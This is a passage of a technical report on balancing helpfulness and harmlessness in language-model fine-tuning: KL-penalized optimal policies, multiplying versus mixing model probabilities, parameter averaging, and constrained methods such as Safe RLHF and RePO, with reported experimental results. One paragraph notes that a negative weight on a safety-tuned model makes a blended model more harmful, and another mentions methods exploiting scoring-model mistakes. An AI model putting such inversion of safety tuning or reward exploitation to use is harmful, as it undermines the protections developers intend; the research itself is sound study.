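Developers usually start from a *reference model* that already writes fluent replies, and train it further to earn a high reward. The reward typically comes from another model that predicts which replies people will prefer. Its predictions are imperfect, and a model trained only to please it can end up worse, so developers also penalize the model for drifting away from the reference. For a given prompt, training maximizes

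E[*R*(*y*)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where *y* is a whole reply drawn from the model π, *R*(*y*) is its reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is the average of log(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)) over the replies that π produces. It is zero if the two models give every reply the same probability, and positive otherwise.

This problem has an exact solution:

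π\*(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) · exp(*R*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve the formula for the reward, which gives *R*(*y*) = β log(π\*(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)) + β log *Z*, and put this into the quantity that training maximizes. The reference model cancels out and leaves β log *Z* − β · KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term is the same for every π, and the second is zero only when π equals π\*.

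### Multiplying probabilities or averaging them

Suppose π₁ is the best model for reward *R*₁ and π₂ the best for *R*₂, with the same reference and the same β. The best model for *wR*₁ + (1 − *w*)*R*₂ is then

π_w(*y*) ∝ π_ref(*y*) · exp([*wR*₁(*y*) + (1 − *w*)*R*₂(*y*)]/β) ∝ π₁(*y*)ʷ · π₂(*y*)¹⁻ʷ,

where ∝ means "equal after rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1". The last step works because the weights add up to 1, so the powers of π_ref inside π₁ and π₂ multiply back to π_ref. Optimizing the weighted sum therefore means multiplying the two models' probabilities, each raised to its weight. A lottery averages them instead, and gives each reply the probability *w*π₁(*y*) + (1 − *w*)π₂(*y*).

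The two can differ greatly. Take a prompt with three possible replies, and weight the models equally.

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 80% | 0.1% | 19.9% |
| Model 2 | 0.1% | 80% | 19.9% |
| Product | 11.1% | 11.1% | 77.9% |
| Lottery | 40.05% | 40.05% | 19.9% |

Before rescaling, the product gives √(0.80 × 0.001) = 0.028 to each of the first two replies and 0.199 to the third. Each model gives reply 3 about a quarter as often as its own favourite, but 199 times as often as the other model's favourite. If β is 1 and the reference makes all three replies equally likely, these probabilities imply rewards of about (6.7, 0), (0, 6.7) and (5.3, 5.3), with the worst reply on each goal set to 0. Reply 3 is a good compromise, like policy D, the assistant that answered ordinary questions well and refused most dangerous ones. The product's expected reward is 4.9 on each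 goal, compared with 3.7 for the lottery.

The product favours a compromise only if its rewards are high enough. Suppose the replies instead have the rewards of policies A, B and C from the start of the report, (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). The product then gives the third reply a probability of only 16 percent. If the third reply has rewards of (6, 6), like policy D, the product gives it 58 percent, although each tuned model gives it less than 2 percent.

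The product is usually the better choice for a developer who wants each reply to serve both goals. It also works as a partial veto, because a reply with a very low probability under either model stays unlikely. Suppose reply 1 is dangerous and model 2, the one tuned for harmlessness, has a weight of 0.8. The product gives reply 1 a probability of 0.9 percent, while the lottery gives it 16 percent. The lottery is better when each model's most probable replies should stay common, for example when the replies should reflect two rival opinions in proportion to their support, or when users see several replies and pick one.

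The lottery can also earn more reward than the product. With A, B and C, the lottery earns 5.00 on each goal and the product earns 4.84. The product gives up some reward to stay close to the reference, which gives C a third of the probability. Once we subtract the penalty for moving away from the reference, the product scores higher, with 4.76 against the lottery's 4.61.

The penalty allows an exception to the rule that a lottery can't score higher than its best member under fixed weights. In the table's example, each tuned model has a penalized score of 3.14 with equal weights, while the lottery scores 3.69 and the product 4.44. The exception arises because the penalty is not linear, and a mixture of two models is closer to the reference than the two models are on average. It disappears if the developer measures the drift of whichever model the lottery draws.

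### Decoding from combined probabilities

There are far too many possible replies to calculate the product for each one. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, therefore apply the formula to one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, which is how language models write. At each step, they run every tuned model on the text so far. For each possible next token, they raise each model's probability to the power of that model's weight and multiply the results. They then choose the token with the highest product.

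Combining the models token by token can miss the best reply. Suppose both models start with "Yes" 60 percent of the time and "No" 40 percent. After "No", both continue in the same way. After "Yes" there are two continuations, and each model chooses a different one 99 percent of the time. For whole replies, the geometric mean of the two models' probabilities is 0.4 for the "No" reply and √(0.594 × 0.006) = 0.06 for each "Yes" reply, so the "No" reply should get 77 percent of the probability. But at the first token the blend uses only the 60 and 40 percent probabilities, so it chooses "Yes". Shi and colleagues acknowledge that working token by token may reduce performance.

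Averaging the models' probabilities at each token isn't a lottery either, because the reply could switch between models mid-sentence. To match a lottery, the weights would have to shift towards whichever model assigned a higher probability to the text so far. Critch and Russell's robot uses the same rule for its two owners.

Shi and colleagues compared their method, decoding from the models' combined probabilities, with averaging the models' parameters and with retraining a model on the weighted sum of rewards for each choice of weights. They tuned Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, one for quality and one for faithfulness to the post. Over eleven weightings, their method generally gave better trade-offs between the two goals than either alternative. On a second task, which required an assistant to be helpful, harmless and humorous, it beat parameter averaging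 on every pair of goals, and by 12.8 percent in overall reward when all three had equal weight. Retraining, however, balanced harmlessness and humor better. In theory, retraining gives the same model as multiplying the probabilities, so the differences between the two come from imperfect training and from decoding.

They also combined a coding model of the same size with two larger models, one tuned for safety and one for general quality. The formula does not strictly apply here, because the coding model had learned from example answers rather than from a penalized reward.

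| Model, or weights on coding, safety and quality | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Toxicity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model | 49.1 | 33 | 41.7 | 5 |
| Safety model | 48.3 | 45.5 | 26.2 | 0 |
| Quality model | 49.4 | 49.5 | 27.4 | 1.1 |
| Blend, 0.33, 0.33 and 0.34 | 55.7 | 48.5 | 22.0 | 0.01 |
| Blend, 0.75, 0.1 and 0.15 | 53.0 | 44 | 45.1 | 0.58 |

A lottery's average score on each test must lie between its members' lowest and highest scores. Both blends beat all three models on reasoning, and the second also beat them on coding. But the first, nearly equal blend was worse at coding than any of the three, so multiplying can also do worse than every lottery on one goal.

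The formula also allows negative weights, as long as the weights sum to 1. Shi and colleagues tested this with one model tuned for helpfulness and one tuned for safety, giving the helpful model a weight of 5 and the safe model a weight of −4. The combination's harmlessness score was −14.9, compared with −8.3 for the helpful model alone. Anyone who can run both models can therefore use the safe one to make the other more dangerous.

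### Why the penalty matters for blending

Blending relies on the penalty to keep information about second-best replies in the tuned models. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with two goals and four possible replies. Each goal has its own best reply, which scores 1 on that goal and −1 on the other. Of the remaining two replies, one scores 1/2 on both goals and the other scores 0 on both. Without a penalty, each tuned model always gives the best reply for its own goal, regardless of which remaining reply scores 1/2, so no method of combining the models' outputs can identify that reply.

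A very small penalty causes similar trouble. *Conditional Language Policy* (Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three replies whose rewards are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75). With β = 0.1, each tuned model should give the compromise a probability of 7.6 percent, and the product then gives it 86 percent. With β = 0.01, each model should give it about one chance in 70 billion. The product still puts nearly all its probability on the compromise, but only if both models get this tiny number right, and training would almost never produce the reply. With no penalty, the probability is zero and the method fails. The paper also proves a bound on the loss from using imperfectly tuned models. The bound grows as the two models' probabilities for the same reply differ more.

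### Finding weights for the worst-served goal

A developer who can't decide how to weight the goals might try to make the model do as well as possible on whichever goal it serves worst. *MPO* (Mixing Preference Optimization; Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best model for this purpose is also a product and shows how to find its weights.

The method first puts the rewards on a common scale by replacing each one with β log(π*ₖ*(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)), where π*ₖ* is the model tuned for goal *k*. A model's penalized score on that goal then simplifies to −β · KL(π ‖ π*ₖ*), so the method selects the model that minimizes the largest divergence from any tuned model. To find the weights, it sums the products over all replies before rescaling and minimizes the logarithm of that sum, averaged over prompts. In the three-reply example, the sum is 1 when either model has all the weight and falls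 to 0.256 at equal weights, which are best by symmetry.

Scoring a policy by the goal it serves worst is nonlinear, but optimizing a weighted sum of the goals is enough here if the weights are right. This is because the penalty breaks ties between policies, as the entropy bonus did in the patrol example.

Wang, Gui and colleagues tuned Qwen 2.5-7B separately for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then compared each model's replies with those of the reference model. The table gives the win rates for β = 0.5, excluding ties. The lottery row is the average of the first three rows, which is approximate because ties are excluded.

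| Model | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned for helpfulness | 56.1% | 47.6% | 48.8% | 47.6% |
| Tuned for harmlessness | 45.7% | 54.3% | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| Tuned for humor | 41.8% | 44.6% | 62.2% | 41.8% |
| Equal lottery over these three | 47.9% | 48.8% | 49.4% | 47.9% |
| Averaged parameters, equal weights | 51.9% | 53.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on the worst goal | 46.1% | 53.8% | 54.8% | 46.1% |
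| Product with learned weights | 54.9% | 53.1% | 57.1% | 53.1% |

The product beats the equal lottery by at least 4 points on every goal. Its three win rates add up to 165, compared with 152.5 for the best single model, so it beats every lottery over the three models when the goals are weighted equally. The other two combined models also have higher totals than any single model, but only by 2 or 3 points. On this task, therefore, training on several goals produced compromises like D rather than C.

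The results depended heavily on the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, the product again had the highest minimum, but that minimum was only 46.3 percent, so its helpfulness was worse than the reference model's. The comparison with averaged parameters also mixes two effects, since only the product had learned weights. Learning the weights took about 2.5 hours on a graphics processor, compared with about 10 hours for reinforcement learning on the combined rewards.

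### Averaging parameters

Multiplying probabilities requires running every tuned model for every token. In *Rewarded soups* (2023), Ramé and colleagues instead average the models' parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and run only the resulting model.

Parameter averaging makes little sense for unrelated networks, but these models start from the same reference and may stay close to it. For small changes, a network's output varies almost linearly with its parameters, so averaging parameters is nearly the same as averaging outputs. If the outputs are log token probabilities, averaging them amounts to applying the product rule token by token. The match is exact if the models differ only in a final linear layer, as Shi and colleagues point out.

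*Rewarded soups* analyses the case in which each reward falls off with the square of the distance from its own best parameters. Suppose each of two models scores 1 on its own goal and 0 on the other. The model halfway between them then scores 0.75 on both goals, while choosing between the two models by coin toss averages 0.5 on each. The halfway model is the best at equal weights if the two rewards fall off at the same rate in every direction. It falls short of the best weighted score by at most 0.03 if the rates differ by a factor of up to 2, and by at most 0.17 if they differ by a factor of up to 10.

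Real rewards may not have this shape, and Shi and colleagues prove that averaging parameters may not be able to produce the best model. One problem is that different parameters can produce the same behaviour. For example, reversing the signs of two matrices in an attention layer can leave its output unchanged, but averaging the original matrices with the reversed ones gives zero. Models tuned from the same reference are unlikely to differ in this way, which may explain why averaging works as well as it does.

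Even when averaging works, the best proportions may not match the user's weights. In *Evolutionary Soups*, Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) found that using those weights directly as proportions lost up to 24.7 percent of the attainable score on a summarization task. They also argue that safe and risky prompts need different proportions. They train a small network to set the proportions from the text, separately for each layer of the model.

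### One model for every weighting

Another option is to train a single model that takes the goals' weights as an input. In each training step, Wang, Kidambi and colleagues pick weights at random, average several sets of parameters in those proportions, generate a reply and update the parameters to improve the reply's weighted, penalized reward. The resulting model works like a parameter average, except that it has been trained at intermediate weights as well as at the extremes.

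They tested this on news summaries with T5, a small language model. The rewards measured factual consistency, similarity to a human-written summary and overall quality. At intermediate weights, the new method consistently beat averaging separately tuned models. When only one goal counted, the separate models did better, as one would expect, since each had trained only on that goal. A version that averaged only the attention layers did nearly as well as the full version, using about a fifth of the extra memory.

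In a further test, Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared summaries of 2,000 articles, judging conciseness when the weights favoured consistency and quality when they favoured quality. The attention-only version's win rate was 9.5 points higher than that of averaging separate models, and 16.5 points higher than that of a model that read the weights as part of its prompt. In experiments with different model sizes, prompting gave almost the same trade-off at every weighting on the smallest T5 but worked much better on a larger one.

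He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, also put the user's preferences in the prompt, but use them both as weights on the rewards and as targets for them. During training, they add a penalty when the average rewards are too far from these targets. They balance this penalty against the weighted reward using an approximation that takes little compute, and they update only a small set of added parameters. This lets them tune a 7-billion-parameter model for many preferences on one graphics processor.

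### Do fixed weights miss part of the front?

Several recent papers give a more basic reason for avoiding fixed weights. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write that fixed weighting "provably fails to capture non-convex Pareto fronts", and consider this especially serious for language models. Kong and colleagues make a similar claim. Weighted sums do miss solutions in the dents of a non-convex front, as in Deep Sea Treasure, but this matters only if language models have such a front.

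In theory, there is no need to choose at random among language models tuned for different goals, as long as a single model can choose its replies at random. Lu, Herman and Yu's theorem for stochastic policies then applies, so the attainable expected rewards form a convex set. With a KL penalty, each weighting also has a single best policy, and every Pareto-optimal policy is best under some weighting, as *SURF* shows for agents that can reach every state.

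Lu, Wang and colleagues argue correctly that the mapping from a model's parameters to its scores is non-convex, but this does not make the front non-convex. Suppose a single parameter determines, through a complicated formula, the probability *p* of giving reply A instead of reply B. The expected rewards are still (10*p*, 10(1 − *p*)), which lie on a straight line. The formula can make the best *p* hard to find, but it can't remove points from the line if every value of *p* is available.

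A published graph may still dip below the straight line between the two tuned models, because papers usually plot rewards without subtracting the penalty that training subtracts. In the earlier example with replies A, B and C, the two models score about (10, 0) and (0, 10), and equal weights give (4.84, 4.84), just below that line. This point is the best available once we include the penalty, although on the graph it looks like a failure of weighting.

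Restricting the available models can create real dents. A developer who averages two models' parameters can reach only the models along one path, and the expected rewards of those models may form a curve of any shape. Always choosing the most likely token can also create dents, because it removes the randomness that the theorem relies on. This effect is smaller with many prompts, since a model can favour one goal on some prompts and the other goal on the rest. In either case, choosing at random between two available models fills the dent if only average rewards matter.

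Even a front without dents can be hard to explore by varying the weights. If A and B are the only replies, the reference model favours neither and β = 1, the tuned model gives A with probability 12 percent at *w* = 0.4, 50 percent at 0.5 and 88 percent at 0.6. Of eleven evenly spaced weights from 0 to 1, eight produce a model that gives the same reply more than 98 percent of the time. *SURF* estimates how far each change in the weights moves the policy along the front, then chooses weights that space the policies evenly along it.

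He and colleagues saw an extreme version of the problem in a simple game about fishing and gathering wood. They trained agents with nine weightings from 0.1 to 0.9, and every agent ended up serving mainly one goal. A straight or nearly straight front is enough to cause this, as on the patrol, so the front doesn't have to be non-convex.

### Better optimization or a different score

Training may also miss good compromises because it optimizes the weighted sum badly. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* by training simulated robots with PPO, a standard learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. The goals required opposing updates in 36 to 53 percent of training steps. Adding up the weighted learning signals before each update cancelled as much as 60 to 65 percent of their total size.

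Ambadkar and colleagues' remedy keeps the weights fixed for each request but applies PPO's limit to each goal separately before adding up the results. It also encourages the agent to behave differently under different weights. On a task in which a humanoid robot had to run fast and save energy, the method's hypervolume, the area that its policies dominate, was nearly twice that of the best competing method. The researchers attribute the gains to better optimization and say that their method would still miss the middle policies in Deep Sea Treasure.

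The language-model results of Lu, Wang and colleagues fit the same explanation. They trained Qwen3-8B to solve math problems correctly, briefly and clearly. One of their methods scales up all rewards by the same factor whenever training extends the front. Compared with fixed weights, it improved the average score on all three goals in four of nine settings, with mixed results in the other five. Because this scaling doesn't change the ratio between the weights, the improvement must come from how training proceeds, not from reaching points that those weights rule out. Their other method changes the ratios during training, as does a method in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026). Such methods can be useful even on a convex front, for instance by shifting effort away from a goal that the model has already mastered.

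Replacing the weighted sum with a nonlinear score can make optimization harder. Ambadkar and colleagues tried four ways of doing this with PPO, and all of them made training unstable or worse:

- A smooth version of the maximum over the goals behaved like a weighted sum at mild settings. At strong settings, it put nearly all the pressure on one goal.
- Adding a pull towards the best policies found so far rewarded the agent for being in a promising state, whatever action it took there.
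- Weights based on Nash bargaining, the rule that multiplies the parties' gains, magnified small errors in the estimated gains.
- Switching between linear and nonlinear scoring caused abrupt changes in the effective weights.

They trace all four failures to PPO's limit on updates, which relies on a learning signal that the score does not distort. They report no scores for these attempts, and their account concerns robots rather than language models, so it is a warning about combining nonlinear scores with PPO, not a general result.

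*A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that switching from a weighted sum to a smoothed Chebyshev score lowered hypervolume from 1.24 to 1.00 on a simulated running robot. However, the printed formula approximates the largest weighted reward, so an agent that maximizes it gains most by improving on its strongest goal. Chebyshev scalarization should instead favor improvement on the weakest goal. If the experiment used the formula as printed, the result is weak evidence about scores that favor balance among goals.

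Nonlinear scores have done better where the front is non-convex. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a set of resource-allocation problems, includes some strongly non-convex fronts, and on these a smoothed Chebyshev score gave the most reliable hypervolume of the scores tested. The ideal point is not known in advance, so the experiment used a running estimate, updated as training produced better results.

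## A language model trained under a safety limit

Developers who can't say how much helpfulness a unit of harmlessness is worth may still be able to say how much harm they will accept. They can then treat harm as a constraint, as the walking robot's designers did with height. Training maximizes

E[*R*(*y*)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[*C*(*y*)] ≤ *d*,

where *R*(*y*) scores how helpful a reply is, *C*(*y*) is its *cost*, a score for harm, and *d* is the limit. The averages cover prompts as well as replies, and the KL term is again the penalty for drifting from the reference model. That penalty makes this problem easier than the patrol robot's, because the right weights now have only one best policy. The difficulty lies in the limit, which applies to an average.

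### Separate scores for help and harm

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied this approach to language models in *Safe RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way of training a model on people's preferences. They started with Alpaca-7B, a small chat model that gave harmful replies to about half of their test prompts. In each of three rounds, they collected replies, had crowdworkers label them, trained the scoring models and fine-tuned the language model. From the second round on, researchers also wrote prompts designed to attack the latest version.

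The crowdworkers marked a reply as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or privacy violation. They also ranked replies to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher on helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher on harmlessness. Judging the two qualities separately made the workers more consistent. They agreed with one another 69 percent of the time on helpfulness and 67 percent on safety, compared with 62 percent when they gave a single overall preference.

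Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings. They trained a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, so that unsafe replies should get positive costs and safe ones negative costs. Rankings alone would determine only the differences between costs, so a limit of zero would have no meaning. The sign of the cost matched the label for 95.6 percent of test replies in the first round and about 85 percent in later rounds.

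The language model trains on *R* − λ*C*, and the multiplier changes by the rule

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(*c* − *d*),

where *c* is a moving average of recent costs and α sets the speed. Using the logarithm keeps λ positive. The limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

By human judgement, the share of harmful replies fell from 53.08 percent to 2.45 percent. The final model also gained 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness in Elo ratings, which summarize head-to-head comparisons. On the usual Elo scale, these gains mean that people prefer its replies to Alpaca's about 89 percent of the time for helpfulness and 80 percent for harmlessness.

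For comparison, Dai and colleagues trained models on *R* − ν*C* with ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 judged the results. The extreme weights improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but did worse than the adjusted multiplier.

### Why the right multiplier is enough

Despite that result, fixed weights can in theory express a safety limit. Suppose two different models both got the highest penalized score at some λ. A third model that gave every reply the average of their probabilities would have the average of their rewards and costs, but a smaller KL penalty than their average, so it would score higher than either. The best model at each λ is therefore unique. At the correct multiplier, the solution to the constrained problem is also a best model for the weighted problem, so it must be that unique model. On the patrol, by contrast,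 the correct multipliers made every policy tie.

By the same argument, a lottery is unnecessary, because the averaged model has the same expected reward and cost as a random draw between the two, and no more drift.

Take a single dangerous request with two possible replies, which the reference model gives equally often. A full answer has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, while a refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −1. The limit on average cost is −0.5, so the model may answer at most a quarter of the time. Without the KL penalty, it always answers when λ is below 0.5 and always refuses when λ is above 0.5, and at exactly 0.5 every policy ties. With β = 0.1, the best model answers with probability

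1 / (1 + exp((2λ − 1)/β)),

which is 50 percent at λ = 0.5, 25 percent at about 0.555 and 12 percent at 0.6. So λ = 0.555 selects exactly the permitted rate. The model itself still uses chance, however, and gives the dangerous answer one time in four.

Some fixed weight should therefore have matched Safe RLHF, provided the KL penalty was the same. The seven weights tested were widely spaced and could easily have missed it. The penalties may also have differed, because Safe RLHF's algorithm splits the KL term equally between reward and cost. The penalty's strength relative to helpfulness is then (1 + λ)β/2, which rises with λ. The experiment is stronger evidence that adjusting a multiplier is a convenient way to find a good weight than that no fixed weight would work.

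### Finding the multiplier

Adjusting λ during training can cause oscillation, as it did in the walking robot. In *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) illustrate this risk for language models with a game like the *xy* game above.

But their example leaves out the KL penalty, which damps the spiral. If the player who chooses *x* also incurs a penalty of β*x*²/2, each full turn shrinks the distance from balance whenever β is larger than the step size η. With η = 0.1, as before, and β = 0.5, each turn brings the players about 73 percent closer to balance. With β = 0.05, they still spiral outward. So a language model's KL penalty makes oscillation less likely, but it can still occur, especially when the penalty is weak or the updates are large.

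Li and colleagues adapt the optimistic updates that steadied the walking robot's training. They prove that the final model converges to the constrained optimum if training can set every reply's probability directly. For neural networks, they prove only that it gets within a distance of the optimum that depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent.

One can also avoid the back-and-forth by computing the multiplier before training. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, start from the known formula for the best model at each λ. Substituting it into the weighted problem gives the highest score available at that λ:

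*D*(λ) = β · E*ₓ* [ ln E*ᵧ* exp( (*R*(*y*) − λ(*C*(*y*) − *d*)) / β ) ],

where *x* is a prompt and *y* a reply from the reference model. The correct multiplier is the λ ≥ 0 that makes *D* smallest. In the example with two replies, the minimum is at 0.555. *D* is convex, so a standard algorithm can find the minimum, and because all the replies come from the reference model, nobody has to train anything first. Huang and colleagues prove that the multipliers are unique if some model beats every safety requirement and the requirements don't duplicate one another.

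They tested the method on Alpaca-7B with 128 replies to each of 1,000 prompts. They computed multipliers for eight required improvements in safety, from −1.4 to 5.4 points, and trained one model at each multiplier. The measured improvements were close to the predicted ones, and the models nearly met their limits. When GPT-4 judged the replies, the method balanced helpfulness and safety better than every other method compared, including Safe RLHF.

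The sample limits how accurate the prediction can be. A reply that the reference model writes once in 1,000 attempts has a 12 percent chance of appearing in a sample of 128. If a strict limit can be met only with replies that rare, the computed multiplier may be badly wrong. Errors in the scoring models can also reduce reward and safety, but Huang and colleagues prove that these losses are at most proportional to the errors.

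Several other methods change how or where the multiplier acts:

- *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) trains for helpfulness first and then for safety, with a KL penalty of β/λ in the second step. In theory the order makes no difference, because each step multiplies the reply probabilities by its own factor.
- *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead of an adjusted multiplier.
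- *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the base model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model writes.
- *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends Safe RLHF to models that also handle images, and keeps its multiplier rule.

### What a limit on the average allows

All these methods can solve the constrained problem and still produce an unsafe assistant. Suppose 900 of 1,000 replies have a cost of −0.2 and the other 100 have a cost of 1.8. The average is 0, so the assistant meets a limit of 0 even though a tenth of its replies are harmful. If the harmless replies became more cautious and their cost fell to −1.8, half of all replies could be harmful under the same limit.

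*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation", which can make a model too restrictive on some prompts and unsafe on others. In one of the paper's experiments, nearly half of the starting model's replies were unsafe, but further training under the average limit didn't make it safer because it already met that limit.

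Dai and colleagues originally wanted every reply to have a cost of at most zero. They limited the average cost instead, because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee a limit for every possible reply. Their final model had a low rate of harm, but a limit on the average doesn't ensure that by itself.

Scoring every harmful reply 1 and every harmless one 0 would reduce the problem, because the average would then be the share of harmful replies, and a limit of 0.02 would mean 2 percent. But training would lose information about which of two unsafe replies is worse. When Dai and colleagues replaced the graded scores from their cost model with the output of a plain safety classifier, training reduced harm much less.

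A high-confidence guarantee doesn't solve the problem if it still covers only the average. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) first train a model under a deliberately pessimistic limit, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average harmfulness score. They then test the model on prompts held back from training. If a statistical upper bound on its average score exceeds the limit, the algorithm returns no model. If standard statistical assumptions hold and users' prompts resemble the test prompts, the chance of returning a model whose true average exceeds the limit is no higher than a level the developer chooses.

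The method met stricter limits than Safe RLHF did. With limits of 0, −4 and −7, both methods produced models that met the limit on a large test set. At −9 and −12, only the new method did, though each result comes from a single training run. In another experiment, which permitted a failure rate of 10 percent, none of 30 runs failed. If the true rate were 10 percent, that would happen only about 4 percent of the time. The extra caution did not reduce helpfulness. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 rated the new model more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55 cases and less helpful in 30. It rated the new model more harmless in 46 cases and less harmless in 29.

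Yet a model much like the one with 100 harmful replies in 1,000 could pass the final test. That model's costs have a standard deviation of 0.6, so with 4,000 test prompts and 90 percent confidence, the upper bound is about 0.012 above the measured average. If the harmless replies scored −0.22 instead of −0.2, the model would pass with a tenth of its replies still harmful. The pessimistic limit used in training makes such a model less likely because it penalizes wide variation in costs.

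### Counting only the excess

Peng and colleagues replace each cost with max(*C*(*y*), 0) so that safe replies can't offset unsafe ones. The average can then be zero only if the model never gives an unsafe reply. This is the same limit on expected excess used for the simulated car, applied to replies instead of runs.

Some finite value of the multiplier λ is exactly right for an average limit, but no finite value can exactly meet this stricter limit of zero. At any finite λ, the best model under a KL penalty gives some positive probability to every reply that the reference model might write, including unsafe ones. In Peng and colleagues' algorithm, RePO, λ rises whenever the model gives unsafe replies, up to a fixed cap, and never falls. All replies contribute to training for helpfulness, and unsafe ones also contribute a penalty.

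They compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, the stepwise method described above. The table gives the change in average helpfulness from the starting model, the average cost, and the share of safe replies according to the cost model and to GPT-4.

| Starting model | Method | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe (cost model) | Safe (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
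| | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Safe RLHF rows show safety compensation. On Llama, the average cost was almost 7 points below zero, yet nearly a quarter of the replies had a positive cost. RePO had the largest number of safe replies in every comparison and was no less helpful than the starting model. SACPO was more helpful on Llama, but it failed to meet even the average limit.

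On Llama, RePO also had a much lower average cost than Safe RLHF, so a stricter average limit might have closed part of the gap. On Alpaca, where the averages were similar, RePO still cut the share of unsafe replies from 9.4 to 3.9 percent. The models that guided training also produced the helpfulness and cost scores, which favours any method that learned to exploit their mistakes. Applying the limit to every reply helps only to the extent that the cost model detects harm. GPT-4, which graded a different mix of prompts, also ranked RePO first but rated more than a quarter of its replies unsafe.

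A developer can instead allow a small share of failures. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) apply this idea to fine-tuning an already somewhat safe model for a new task. For each example of a safe reply, they measure how much less likely the model has become to give it. They allow the reply's log probability to fall by more than 0.1, or about 10 percent in probability, in at most 5 percent of the examples.

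A count of failures jumps from one value to the next, so gradient-based training can't use it directly. Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a smoother quantity that is always at least as large. With the settings in their main experiments, this amounts to limiting the average of max(Δ, 0) to 0.005, where Δ is the drop in an example's log probability. RePO uses the same technique. At each step, the algorithm changes the ordinary fine-tuning update only as much as the limit requires.

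In the hardest test, half of the fine-tuning data was harmful replies. The table shows the results for Qwen 3.5-4B on two tasks, classifying the sentiment of a text and solving school math problems. SafeGrad is a rival method that removes conflicts between task updates and safety updates.

| Training | Harmful replies (sentiment) | Accuracy (sentiment) | Harmful replies (math) | Accuracy (math) |
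|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 35.0% | 94.0% | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.6% | 97.3% | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| SafeGrad | 44.5% | 96.7% | 49.5% | 54.2% |
| Limit on failures | 34.0% | 95.7% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

On sentiment, the limit prevented the increase in harm and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. On math, it kept harm near its starting level but eliminated about four fifths of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning. A larger Qwen model did slightly better at math with the limit than without it, so the limit's effect on performance varies by model as well as by task. None of the seven rival methods applies the same kind of update to a limit on the average, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from counting failures.

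A limit that only keeps a model from getting worse leaves any existing harm in place. More than a third of the small model's replies to harmful prompts were harmful at the start, and the limit did not reduce that share. On the two larger models, safety training before fine-tuning had raised the share of harmful replies, from 43 to 55 percent on one and from 55 to 79 percent on the other.

### Limits on the worst replies

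A developer can limit the whole range of harm scores, a middle option between limiting the average and limiting every reply. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the new model's scores with the reference model's at every rank, from the least harmful replies to the most harmful, and aims for the new model to do better at each one. In the paper's experiments, this method produced less harmful replies than Safe RLHF while staying competitive on helpfulness, and it also did better on a separate set of harmful prompts.

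But the training constraint adds up only the improvements and ignores ranks where the new model is worse. Suppose every reply from the reference model has a harm score of 1, while the new model's replies score −1 nine times in ten and 5 otherwise. The improvements add up to 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the new model meets any requirement up to 1.8, although its worst replies are far more harmful than the reference model's. The paper also proposes giving more weight to the most harmful ranks, which reduces this problem.

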